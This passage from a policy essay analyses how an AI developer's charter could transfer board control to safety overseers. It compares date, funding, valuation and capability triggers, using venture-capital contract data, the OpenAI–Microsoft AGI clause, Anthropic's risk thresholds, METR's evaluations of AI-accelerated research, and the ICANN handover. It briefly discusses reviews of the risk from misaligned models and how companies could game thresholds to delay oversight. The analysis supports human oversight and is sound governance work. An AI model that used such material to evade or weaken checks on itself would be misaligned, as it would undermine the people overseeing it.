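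Date and departure triggers work well together if the charter uses whichever comes first. Requiring both can postpone the transfer indefinitely. At the image-sharing site Pinterest, for example, a founder's extra votes end after seven years only if the founder has also sold more than half of the original holding, so a founder who doesn't sell can keep them. For an AI developer, each step should have a deadline, and a departure should only be able to bring the step forward. With seven founders leaving independently at 10% a year, and a threshold like Anthropic's, a ten-year deadline would trigger the step in about half of cases. A four-year deadline would trigger it in about 96%, and the departure trigger would matter mainly if the founding team suddenly broke up.

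## Triggers set by money raised, valuation or ownership

Unlike a fixed date, a financial trigger takes effect sooner the faster a company grows. Investors in young companies have long used such triggers to determine when they or the founders should be in charge, and economists have a theory of why. That theory is about conflicts between founders and investors, so only part of it applies to safety overseers.

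### Why contracts tie control to a signal

The standard model comes from Aghion and Bolton's *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). An entrepreneur has an idea but no money, and an investor has the money. The project will produce cash, which the two can share, and private benefits such as pride and reputation, which only the entrepreneur enjoys. Later, someone will have to make a decision that the contract could not spell out in advance, such as whether to close the project. By then both will know how the project is going, but neither could prove it in court. A court can check only a signal, such as earnings, that usually moves with the project's condition. The contract therefore can't require closing the project if it is hopeless, but it can let the investor decide if earnings fall below a certain level.

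In a numerical example from Hart's *Financial Contracting* (2001), the entrepreneur receives 10% of the cash and values continuing the project at $100. Continuing loses either $200 or $80 in cash.

| Cash lost by carrying on | Best decision overall | Entrepreneur's choice | Investor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Close | Carry on | Close |
| $80 | Carry on | Carry on | Close |

When the loss is $200, the entrepreneur bears only $20 of it and so continues the project for the $100 private benefit. When the loss is $80, the investor closes the project even though the benefit exceeds the loss, because that benefit is worth nothing to the investor. The best contract therefore gives the investor control when the loss is $200 and the entrepreneur control when it is $80.

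This works only if the signal is accurate. Suppose that the two cases are equally likely and that the parties can't renegotiate later. Permanent investor control wastes $20 in the second case, or $10 on average. A wrong signal wastes $100 if it leaves the entrepreneur in control of the worse project and $20 if it gives the investor control of the better one, so a mistake wastes $60 on average. Control that follows the signal therefore beats permanent investor control only if the signal is right more than five times in six.

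Who holds control can also depend on how much money the entrepreneur needs. In the model in *Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (Vauhkonen, 2003), an entrepreneur who needs little can keep control throughout, one who needs more has to accept control that depends on a signal, and one who needs a great deal has to hand it over from the start. The model also has a middle stage in which neither side has control and neutral directors might settle disagreements. A phased transfer could include a similar stage between founder control and overseer control.

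### What changes when the new holders are safety overseers

In the model, the investor takes over when the project goes badly. In a later model by Yerramilli (2011), managers likewise keep control only after good results, or not at all. Under a financial trigger for safety overseers, by contrast, the founders lose control when the company has raised a lot of money or become very valuable. Hart considers this possibility, since a successful company may outgrow its founder, but suggests that investors' contracts avoid it because founders would have little reason to work hard if success led to their dismissal. They could even waste money to make a good year look bad.

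That objection is weaker for an AI developer. The founders keep their shares and wealth, and slower growth in a dangerous technology may not hurt the public. Disguised growth is a bigger worry, because a company that hides its size to avoid a trigger becomes harder to oversee.

The model also includes only the entrepreneur and the investor, and earnings are a useful signal of harm to the public only if they rise and fall with it. In Hart's first case, an investor without control could pay the entrepreneur between $80 and $180 to close the project, and both would gain. Safety overseers don't have the money to make such payments, so holding the right powers at the right time matters more for them than it does for investors.

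### What venture capitalists put in their contracts

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, compared this theory with the contracts behind 213 investments made in 119 young companies between 1986 and 1999. The contracts came from 14 venture-capital firms, which were not a random sample. But the firms were experienced investors who could afford good lawyers, so their choices are informative.

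Investors had a majority of board seats in 25% of the rounds and founders in 14%. In the other 61% neither did, and directors whom both sides had agreed on had the deciding votes. About 18% of rounds had a clause that changed the board if the company did badly. If those clauses had taken effect, investors would have had a majority in 36% of rounds.

The trigger for moving board seats was nearly always a missed payment. In most rounds, investors could demand their money back after a period, typically five years, and some contracts gave them extra seats if the company failed to pay. Only one round tied board seats to a financial target, giving investors three more seats if the company's net worth fell too low. One other round gave them a majority if the company did not hire a chief executive within nine months. Voting rights depended on a wider range of tests, including earnings, but for control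 of the board investors mostly chose an event that nobody could dispute.

They also used fewer performance targets in volatile industries with heavy research spending, where founders tended to earn their shares by staying at the company instead. Kaplan and Stromberg suggest that targets are a poorer guide to real performance in these industries. The finding concerns founders' shares and not their control, but AI development is an extreme case of such an industry.

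In 95% of rounds, investors would lose their special rights if the company listed its shares at a high enough price, typically three times what the investors had paid. None of these clauses depended on sales or profit. Founders and their lawyers are therefore used to founders gaining control when the company succeeds, so a designer who wants success to reduce founders' control should expect a harder negotiation.

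### Four measures compared

| Measure | Who can verify it | Who can manipulate it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total funds raised | An auditor, from bank records and share issues | Founders and investors, by using loans or suppliers' credit | Outside capital, and dependence on the people who supply it |
| Valuation | Anyone, once the company is listed; before that, the parties to the latest funding round | Founders and investors, through the terms of a round | Expected profit |
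| Revenue | An auditor | Managers, by moving sales between years or changing what they count | Customers' use of the products |
| Founders' remaining stake | The company, from its share register | Founders, by selling, giving away or keeping shares | The founders' financial commitment |

**Total funds raised** never falls, so nobody can argue that a step should be reversed. The charter still has to define it, because many companies borrow through notes that later turn into shares, and those shares may be worth far more than the original loan. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion accounting loss at Anthropic to notes that the company had to revalue when its stock rose. Counting only the cash received would avoid a dispute about the value of the notes.

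Before a company lists, its founders can influence its **valuation** through the terms they offer investors. The usual figure multiplies the latest price per share by the total number of shares. But in all but one of the rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, the investors' claims ranked ahead of the founders' if the company failed. Investors will pay more for shares with that protection, so founders can raise or lower the headline valuation by changing how much of it they offer. Market prices are harder to manipulate but fluctuate more. A charter could use the average price over several months and state that a later fall doesn't reverse a transfer of control that has already been triggered.

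**Revenue** figures come from audited accounts, which appear months after the sales. They also miss models that a developer keeps for its own research, which may be its most capable ones. Winden suggests the opposite trigger, which would end founder control if revenue, income or the share price stayed below its level at listing for two or three years. He warns that managers might adjust the accounts to pass the test. Such a trigger could protect investors from a failing founder, but it would do little for safety because it takes effect when the company is shrinking.

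### Dilution and divestment

Of the four measures, sunset provisions commonly use only the founders' remaining stake. A dilution sunset depends on what fraction of all shares are high-vote shares, and a divestment sunset depends on how many high-vote shares the holders have sold.

Suppose a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, and those 20 carry extra votes. One charter sets a dilution threshold of 10%, ending the extra votes if the founder's stake falls below 10% of all shares. Another ends them if the founder sells more than half of the original holding. If the company issues more than 100 new ordinary shares to pay for growth, only the first trigger fires, although the founder has sold nothing. If the founder sells 11 shares instead, both fire.

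Among the 48 companies with dilution sunsets in Winden's sample, just over half used the 10% threshold. This is a very weak limit, because a founder with ten votes per share loses the voting majority anyway at about 9% of the shares. The review site Yelp switched to a single class of stock when it crossed its 10% threshold in 2016. Divestment thresholds vary more. Ford's was 47.5% of the high-vote shares then outstanding, and the property company Forest City's was below 1%. The threshold for the founders of Snap, which owns Snapchat, was 30% of their holding at listing.

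Winden prefers divestment to dilution as a trigger. A founder who sells shares is probably less committed to the company, whereas one whose stake shrinks because the company is raising capital may be doing what investors want. A dilution trigger could also lead founders to refuse money the company needs. For AI safety, dilution is in one way the better trigger, because new capital can pay for larger training runs, while a founder's sale of shares to buy a house has almost no connection with danger. But founders could avoid dilution by borrowing the money, and the training runs would still go ahead.

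Ownership triggers are also hard to apply to Anthropic's structure. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, but the founders' joint majority comes from a single Class F share. An ordinary dilution sunset would have ended that majority on the first day, because one share is a tiny fraction of billions. A test of the founders' total ownership would make more sense, but keeping their promise to give away most of their stock could trigger the sunset. If gifts were exempt, a founder could avoid the trigger by giving shares to a foundation that the founder controls.

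Ownership levels can also determine which of two dates applies to a transfer. At the drug company Ironwood, the high-vote shares were to convert eight years after listing if they had fallen below certain fractions of the stock, and otherwise after 28 years. An AI developer would need a much shorter limit than 28 years, but the structure is useful because the transfer happens in either case.

### When growth is faster or slower than expected

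If a company worth *V* grows at a yearly rate *g*, it reaches a valuation of *T* after

ln(*T*/*V*) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

Take a company worth $10 billion.

| Growth in value | Years to $100 billion | Years to $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by half each year | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Doubles each year | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Triples each year | 2.1 | 2.7 |

A designer who expects the valuation to grow 50% a year and sets the trigger at $100 billion is planning for a transfer in nearly six years. If the valuation triples each year instead, the overseers have 3.6 years less to prepare. If the designer expects tripling and the valuation grows 50% a year, the founders keep control for 3.6 years longer than planned. Choosing a different trigger value doesn't solve this, because the transfer dates at different growth rates remain far apart.

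Private valuations add a delay because they change only when the company raises money. A company that triples in value each year and raises money at the end of each year could be worth $90 billion at its second round and $270 billion at its third. A $100 billion trigger would then fire almost a year after the company had passed that value, when it was worth nearly three times as much.

An early transfer can be right if the company is growing quickly because its AI is improving quickly, since the overseers should then arrive sooner. Investors' excitement about AI does not by itself change the danger. A backstop date limits how late the transfer can come. With a backstop of four years, the transfer in this example would come after 2.1 or 4 years, instead of 2.1 or 5.7. A notice period between the trigger and the transfer helps when the trigger comes early, because it gives the overseers time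 to recruit.

### Whether money tracks danger

Money raised measures how much a company has needed from investors rather than what its AI can do. Investors may also have the most leverage just when the trigger is about to fire. Suppose the trigger is $6 billion, the company has raised $5.5 billion, and an investor is considering putting in another $1 billion, which would start the transfer. If the company can't pay for its next model without that money, the investor can insist on raising the trigger to $20 billion first, and the founders may be happy to agree.

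Venture-capital contracts suggest that this is a real risk. Investors had a board majority in 12% of first rounds but 25% of all rounds. Kaplan and Stromberg found that investors' control increased over time, and explained that founders give up control in exchange for more money. But Hart, who relied on an earlier version of the study, reported that investors had less control in late rounds. Anthropic passed its own $6 billion trigger without any public sign of such a demand, but one company in a period of eager investors doesn't prove much. A low threshold is safer than a high one, because the company passes it before it needs enormous sums and before any investor becomes hard to replace.

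The reply to the objection is that money is easier to verify than capability. It also pays for the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, so it should track capability to some degree.

However, total funds raised is a rather poor measure of computing power. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had spent very little of the money it had raised by October 2026, yet its computing commitments were more than five times the total raised. A developer that pays for its computing out of revenue could also stop raising funds, and then a funding trigger would never fire, however powerful its models became.

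Spending on computing would be a better financial trigger. The supplier also has a record of each payment, so the developer would find it hard to understate the total without the supplier's help. The definition of spending should include chips the developer owns and computing that an affiliate or partner pays for on its behalf. An outside auditor, not the board, should certify when spending passes the threshold.

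The threshold should also fall over time, because the same money buys more capable AI each year. Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every year. After three years, $1 billion would achieve what $8 billion did at the start, so a fixed threshold would allow far more capability than the designer intended. If the threshold also halved each year, a company that started at a tenth of the threshold and increased its spending by 50% a year would reach it in 2.1 years instead of 5.7. Nobody knows the real rate in advance, and a single cheap discovery could make any spending threshold too high.

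## Triggers set by what the AI can do

A capability trigger depends on what the AI can do, so unlike a spending threshold, it doesn't need adjusting as AI gets cheaper to build. In principle, it is the best trigger for transferring control to safety overseers, because they take over when a bad decision about a model could do a lot of damage, and nobody has to guess in advance when that will be.

A capability trigger is hard to write because people who disagree about whether control should move must still be able to agree on whether the trigger has fired. OpenAI and Microsoft had one in their contract for almost seven years and rewrote it twice before they gave it up.

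### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The deal excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself. The contract, which later became an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, used OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that does better than humans at "most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, and GeekWire reports that this would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

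That definition doesn't include a test for whether a system meets it. "Most" could refer to occupations, working hours or wages, and a system might do better work than people but cost more. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure this before the system was in wide use. The vagueness probably seemed harmless in 2019, when AGI looked remote.

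The companies then tried a definition based on money. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) recounts a December 2024 report by The Information on a 2023 agreement between them. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. An auditor can count profits already earned, but judging whether systems could generate them requires a forecast. The figure also has little to do with danger, since a model that could design a weapon might earn nothing. The definition did protect Microsoft, which would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay the early investors in full.

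In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI did not say who would appoint the panel or what test it would apply. The new terms also made a declaration of AGI matter less, because they set end dates for several of Microsoft's rights.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement did not mention the AGI clause, but Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported this.

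| What was at stake | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, even after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Not announced |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap |

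The companies kept the dates but dropped the capability test. Where they still needed an end point for the payments, they replaced AGI with a calendar year.

### Who gained from declaring or denying AGI

OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI, and Microsoft stood to gain from preventing one. Reuters estimated that OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion, so a panel verdict confirming AGI would have been worth over $4 billion a year to OpenAI. Amazon's contribution to a later funding round could also depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI, which gave OpenAI another reason to declare it.

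The two chief executives' views matched their companies' interests. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "we built AGI". Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed such milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and suggested waiting for the world economy to grow by 10%. Both may have been sincere, but a definition that allowed both views could not settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

Microsoft could also bargain over the clause itself, because its first investment had come with a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for a restructuring, and funding led by SoftBank depended on completing it by the end of the year. When the two companies agreed on the restructuring, they also weakened the AGI clause. A party that stands to lose from a trigger can wait until the other side urgently needs something from it, and then ask for the trigger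 to be removed.

In a phased transfer, the founders would have a reason to deny that the threshold had been reached, as Microsoft does, and would know the models in detail, as OpenAI does. The overseers would be biased toward saying it had been reached. As with extensions of a fixed date, someone who gains no power either way should decide. The charter should name the judges, or the body that appoints them, before anyone knows which answer will suit them.

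Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague terms in these bonds led to long lawsuits, so issuers moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a named place. Companies that buy experimental drugs promise extra payments if the US regulator approves the drug by a certain date. Both kinds of trigger depend on a measurement or decision by someone outside the deal. AI has no agreed measurement comparable to wind speed, and no regulator whose approval could act as a trigger, so a designer has to choose among less perfect measures.

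### Thresholds in a developer's own safety framework

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards. A charter could transfer control when a model reaches one of those levels. The developer has already defined the levels, and its staff already test for them.

But the developer can also redraft these thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Such changes may be justified, since knowledge of the risks is improving. But if a charter refers to the developer's framework "as amended", management can postpone the transfer of control by editing the framework. The charter should state the threshold in full and let the company change it only with the overseers'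 consent.

The developer is normally the first to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and it can make mistakes even in good faith. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch misuse. The gap involved chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had not noticed it earlier.

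Tying control to a framework could also damage the framework. At present, a company that declares a threshold crossed has to pay for better safeguards. If its founders would also lose control of the board, they would have a much stronger reason to test less thoroughly or interpret the results generously. That would delay the safeguards as well as the transfer, which is worse than delaying the transfer alone. It would be safer to use framework thresholds for modest steps, such as giving overseers more information or a veto over one release, and to transfer the board majority only on the basis of a test that the company doesn't run.

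Taking a modest step too early loses the company some time but gives the overseers some practice. If the step comes too late, people who can misuse the model may already have it, and new directors cannot recall weights that someone has copied.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Another possible trigger is the point at which AI substantially accelerates the building of better AI. A company whose models help to design their successors could soon be moving faster than overseers can follow. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold of this kind. In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold has two conditions:

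- The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- This is plausibly the result of AI automating the research, and not of faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then studied the question with extensive access to the company's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of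 the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, looked back at the models the company had in July.

| When in 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Faster, but not twice as fast |
| Late September | Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
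| Early November | Anthropic's share-sale filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold |
| 6 November | Cotra, who works at METR but not on the study | The threshold for dramatic acceleration seems to have been crossed |

If control of the board had depended on this threshold, the disagreement between "may imminently meet" and "already crossed" would have led to a lawsuit. Both statements could have been honest, because the threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's range. A charter therefore has to specify how sure the judge must be. Assuming the uncertainty stays proportional to the estimate, the trigger fires at a central estimate of about 3.1 if the judge must be confident that progress has doubled, with even the low end of the range above 2, and at about 1.3 if the judge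 need only find that progress may have doubled.

The choice between standards of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose that moving control too late would do nine times as much harm as moving it too early. If *p* is the probability that the AI has crossed the threshold, waiting has the higher expected harm when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10%. Founders would dispute the nine-to-one ratio. But a charter that doesn't specify a standard of proof will in practice favour waiting, because the founders keep control until someone proves that they should lose it.

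It also matters whether the charter measures the speed of overall progress, of improvements in methods, or of researchers' labour. Overall progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress on their own. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in methods, or about four to nine times. Cotra's best guess for the present is about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

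A trigger that fires "when AI doubles researchers' output" would come much earlier than Anthropic's. On Cotra's simple model, doubling the labour makes methods improve about 1.4 times (√2) as fast. If better methods normally provide between half and two-thirds of overall progress, overall progress then speeds up by only about 20% to 28%. The earlier trigger might suit an early step in the transfer, but the designer should know which of the two triggers the charter uses.

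The second condition in Anthropic's threshold, that AI caused the speed-up, would be a mistake in a charter. It makes sense for a company studying automation, but very fast progress gives overseers less time to react regardless of its cause. It is also the hardest part of the threshold to prove in public, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

A transfer triggered by this measure might come too early, in response to a brief burst of progress, and founders could lose their majority because of one good year. A late transfer does more harm here than with a trigger based on a fixed capability. If research runs at twice its former speed, a six-month delay covers what used to be a year of progress, and the company's models may be doing much of the work that overseers want to supervise.

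### The length of tasks a system can complete

A simpler measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. If an AI succeeds at half of the tasks that take skilled people 40 hours, its 50% time horizon is 40 hours. To estimate it, testers time people on tasks of many lengths, record how often the AI succeeds, and fit a curve of success rate against task length.

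Anyone with the tasks and access to the model can repeat the test, so this measure is easier to check independently than the others. But the success rate the trigger requires greatly affects when it fires. Suppose the odds of success fall by 45% with each doubling of a task's length. A model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time (a 50% horizon of 40 hours) then has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. If horizons double every four months, a trigger set at 40 hours fires about nine months earlier at the 50% rate than at the 80% rate.

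The larger problem is that testers run out of tasks long enough to measure a model's horizon. To measure a horizon of several weeks, they need many tasks that take people several weeks, and they have to pay people to do them or estimate the times. When a model completes nearly every task, the result shows only that its horizon is longer than the tasks can measure. This has happened with Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, according to the security specialists' reading of its August report. METR's own researchers have the same difficulty, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

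A trigger based on a saturated test might never fire, so the charter should treat saturation as crossing the threshold. A company could then cross the threshold by failing to pay for harder tests, which gives the founders a reason to pay for them. A trigger could also fire too early, because a model can do well on tidy tasks with clear answers and still be poor at running a real project. Transferring control at that point would reduce the founders' freedom for little gain in safety.

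### Whether outsiders could certify a threshold

All three measures need someone to certify the result. Certification has supported transfers of power before, as when the US government checked a list of conditions before giving up its role in the internet's address system in 2016. In AI, METR has come closest to doing this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot it began with, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's access has grown since.

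A certifier that sees only what the company sends it can check the company's argument but not the facts behind it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, which would be too late for a trigger.

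The October review of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, had similar limits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it or redact anything. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. It is honest for a certifier to admit this, but a charter needs an answer even when the evidence is this weak.

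By then Anthropic had agreed to better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company also gave them hardware and office space, and cannot veto what they publish about its risks. It can still require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

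METR's November assessment shows how much an evaluator gains from better access. It drew on figures for training and computing, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff, and it put a number on the acceleration. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers therefore have to take the result largely on trust, and METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

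The problem of secrecy is easier to solve for a transfer of control than for public debate, because the certifier could give the full evidence to the overseers in confidence and publish only the verdict. The next step of the transfer should take effect when the overseers receive the certificate, so that a company can't postpone it by asking to delay publication.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to METR itself. Some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, has too few people, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The last point is the most serious for a designer, because an evaluator that could lose access next month has a reason to avoid an unwelcome verdict, however honest its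 staff are. The charter should therefore guarantee access for a fixed term, require payment for it in advance, and treat any withdrawal of access as if the certifier had declared the threshold crossed.

Better terms don't provide a method of measurement, though. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might undermine human control. This is a serious problem for a trigger defined as "when the AI becomes dangerous", but less so for one defined by a speed or a task length, which outsiders can at least estimate. With guaranteed access, they could probably certify that kind of threshold now, but their judgement would have a wide margin of error.

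### Early-warning levels and a backstop

A developer sees a new capability months before anyone else, because it uses its models before releasing them and never releases some of them. Anthropic's August report covered an internal system called "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5 model. Mowshowitz points out that the recent acceleration is clear only when the data include such internal models. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. A capability trigger must therefore count every model the company has trained, including those it has not released.

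Certification also takes time. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date Anthropic's report covered. The overseers then have to find directors, and Anthropic's trust took up to eighteen months to appoint its majority. If these steps start only when the AI crosses the main threshold, the overseers take charge long after the designer intended.

The remedy is a second, lower threshold that starts the preparations. Suppose that the main threshold is a task length *T*, that the overseers need *m* months from warning to takeover, and that the horizon doubles every *d* months. The early-warning level should then be

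*T* × 2^(−*m*/*d*).

If the main threshold is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the overseers need four months for certification and six for recruitment, then *m* is 10. With a doubling time of four months, the warning level is about 28 hours. If the horizon starts doubling every two months, it reaches the main threshold only five months after the warning, which leaves one month for recruitment after certification. A full ten months of warning would then require a level of 5 hours.

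Such a speed-up is a serious possibility. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's findings that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought and approaching faster. Designers should therefore set the warning level for a faster pace than they expect. A false alarm would do little harm, because reaching the warning level doesn't have to move any board seats. Reaching that level could give the overseers a budget, technical staff, access to internal test results and perhaps a veto over the riskiest releases, and require them to choose their directors.

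The warning should also start a countdown of a set number of months, after which control would move unless the certifier found that the main threshold was still some way off. The founders would then want the certifier to have good evidence and decide quickly, whereas under the usual arrangement they gain from every delay. If the certifier postponed the transfer, it should have to review that decision every few months.

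Even this can fail if the warning level is badly chosen, the tests stop working or the certifier never reaches a verdict. A backstop date limits the damage. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that Microsoft's access to research methods would end when AGI was verified or in 2030, whichever came first. Each step of a control transfer needs the same rule, with a date by which the designer would want control to move even if nobody could prove what the AI could do.

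The leading developers are probably months away from their capability thresholds. A company that expects to meet its threshold "imminently" has no time to write a charter, wait for a warning and then look for overseers. A capability trigger is more useful for a developer some way behind the leaders, or for a later step such as a wider veto. A leading developer that has not begun its transfer should recruit overseers now and give them their first powers on a fixed date.

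## Preparing the new overseers through staged handovers

Overseers who have never seen a developer's test results, or had to decide whether to delay a release, are unlikely to do the job well on their first day. They may also not be in place by then. Anthropic's trust, for example, took up to eighteen months to fill the seat that gave it a majority. A designer therefore has to plan the period between the agreement and the final transfer. Three earlier attempts to hand over control offer some guidance. The US government gave up its role in the internet's naming system, and the executors of the industrialist Robert Bosch passed his company to a foundation and a trust. The AI developer DeepMind spent years seeking independence from Google and didn't get it.

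### The internet's naming system, 2014 to 2016

Internet names end in a top-level domain such as .com or .uk, and the root zone file is the master list of these domains. Until 2016, an agency of the US Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had to authorize each change to the list. A nonprofit, ICANN, processed the requests under a contract with NTIA, and the company Verisign edited the file. The government had described its role as temporary since 1998.

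On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to leave and asked ICANN to organize a plan. The plan had to have broad support from the people who ran and used the system, and to follow four principles:

- support shared decision-making by companies, engineers, civil society and governments
- keep the naming system secure and stable
- meet the needs of its customers
- keep the internet open

NTIA would not accept a successor led by governments. NTIA's role would stay the same during the planning, and its contract with ICANN was due to expire on 30 September 2015.

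The planners could not meet that date. In May 2015 NTIA asked them how long they needed, and they estimated that planning, government review and implementation would take until at least September 2016. NTIA then extended the contract by one year and kept options for up to three more, according to its *An Update on the IANA Transition*. The extra year lengthened the original timetable by about two-thirds, but it set a new date based on the planners' own estimate.

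ICANN delivered the plan in March 2016, after more than 600 meetings and calls. One part moved the technical work on names to a new subsidiary, which the groups that make naming policy could replace if it performed badly. Another part made ICANN's board answerable to five groups representing users, governments and the industry. Any four of the five could dismiss the entire board. Before such a vote, one group had to petition, a second had to support it, and the board had to have a chance to settle the matter at an open meeting. The groups could enforce the result in a California court. The planners made the transfer of the naming work conditional on these new powers, so the government's supervision could end only if ICANN accepted supervision by the five groups.

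NTIA then had to judge whether the plan met its conditions. With other agencies, it turned each broad principle into detailed questions and recorded its answers with reasons and citations. It also checked the plan against a standard framework for internal controls, and a panel of corporate governance experts reviewed ICANN's new accountability rules. NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (June 2016) concluded that the plan met the conditions.

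Meanwhile, ICANN and Verisign rehearsed the change. For 90 days they ran the real system alongside a copy that omitted NTIA's authorization step. When the test ended on 6 July, ICANN (2016) reported "zero unexplained differences" between the two.

As a last check on readiness, NTIA asked ICANN to report by 12 August 2016 on whether it could finish by the end of September, according to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016). Domain Mondo (2016) quotes a list of four documents that still needed signatures or board approval, and ICANN did not plan to publish the final contract with its new subsidiary until 16 September. NTIA nevertheless let its own contract expire on 30 September, and the handover took effect on 1 October.

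ICANN was well prepared by then. It had done the technical work under contract since 2000, and from 2009, review teams had regularly examined its accountability and recommended improvements. It also gained little power. NTIA described its own role as clerical because it checked only that ICANN had followed the procedures, not whether a change was wise. The case is therefore a better guide to organizing a handover than to whether founders will give up something they value.

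### Robert Bosch's will and the constitution of 1964

Robert Bosch, founder of the German engineering company Bosch, died in 1942. His will outlined three possible ownership structures, and his executors made the final choice, according to a profile of the company on stewards.gr. The structure they chose did not take effect until 1964. It gave most of the company's capital to a charitable foundation and most of the votes to a separate body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand ("industrial trust"). In 2017 the foundation held 92% of the capital (EuropaWire, 2017).

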